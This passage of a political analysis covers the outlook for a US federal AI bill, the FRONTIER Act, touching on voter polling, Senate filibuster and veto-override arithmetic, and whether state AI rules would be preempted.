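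Public opinion gives Democrats a reason to act. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of voters in the midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two subjects, so some may have cared about electricity bills rather than escaped AI agents.

Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to help. If President Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber. In the Senate, that means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans.

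Trump is most likely to veto a bill over preemption, because he has repeatedly asked for a single national standard. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it imperfect in July but argued that Congress needed a bill that could pass and "get signed into law". Getting Trump's signature may require a ceiling on state rules. A bill with a full savings clause would do what the attorneys general asked, but Trump would be more likely to veto it. Its sponsors could attach it to legislation that he needs, such as the annual defence bill, as Republican leaders tried to do with their ban on state AI laws in 2025.
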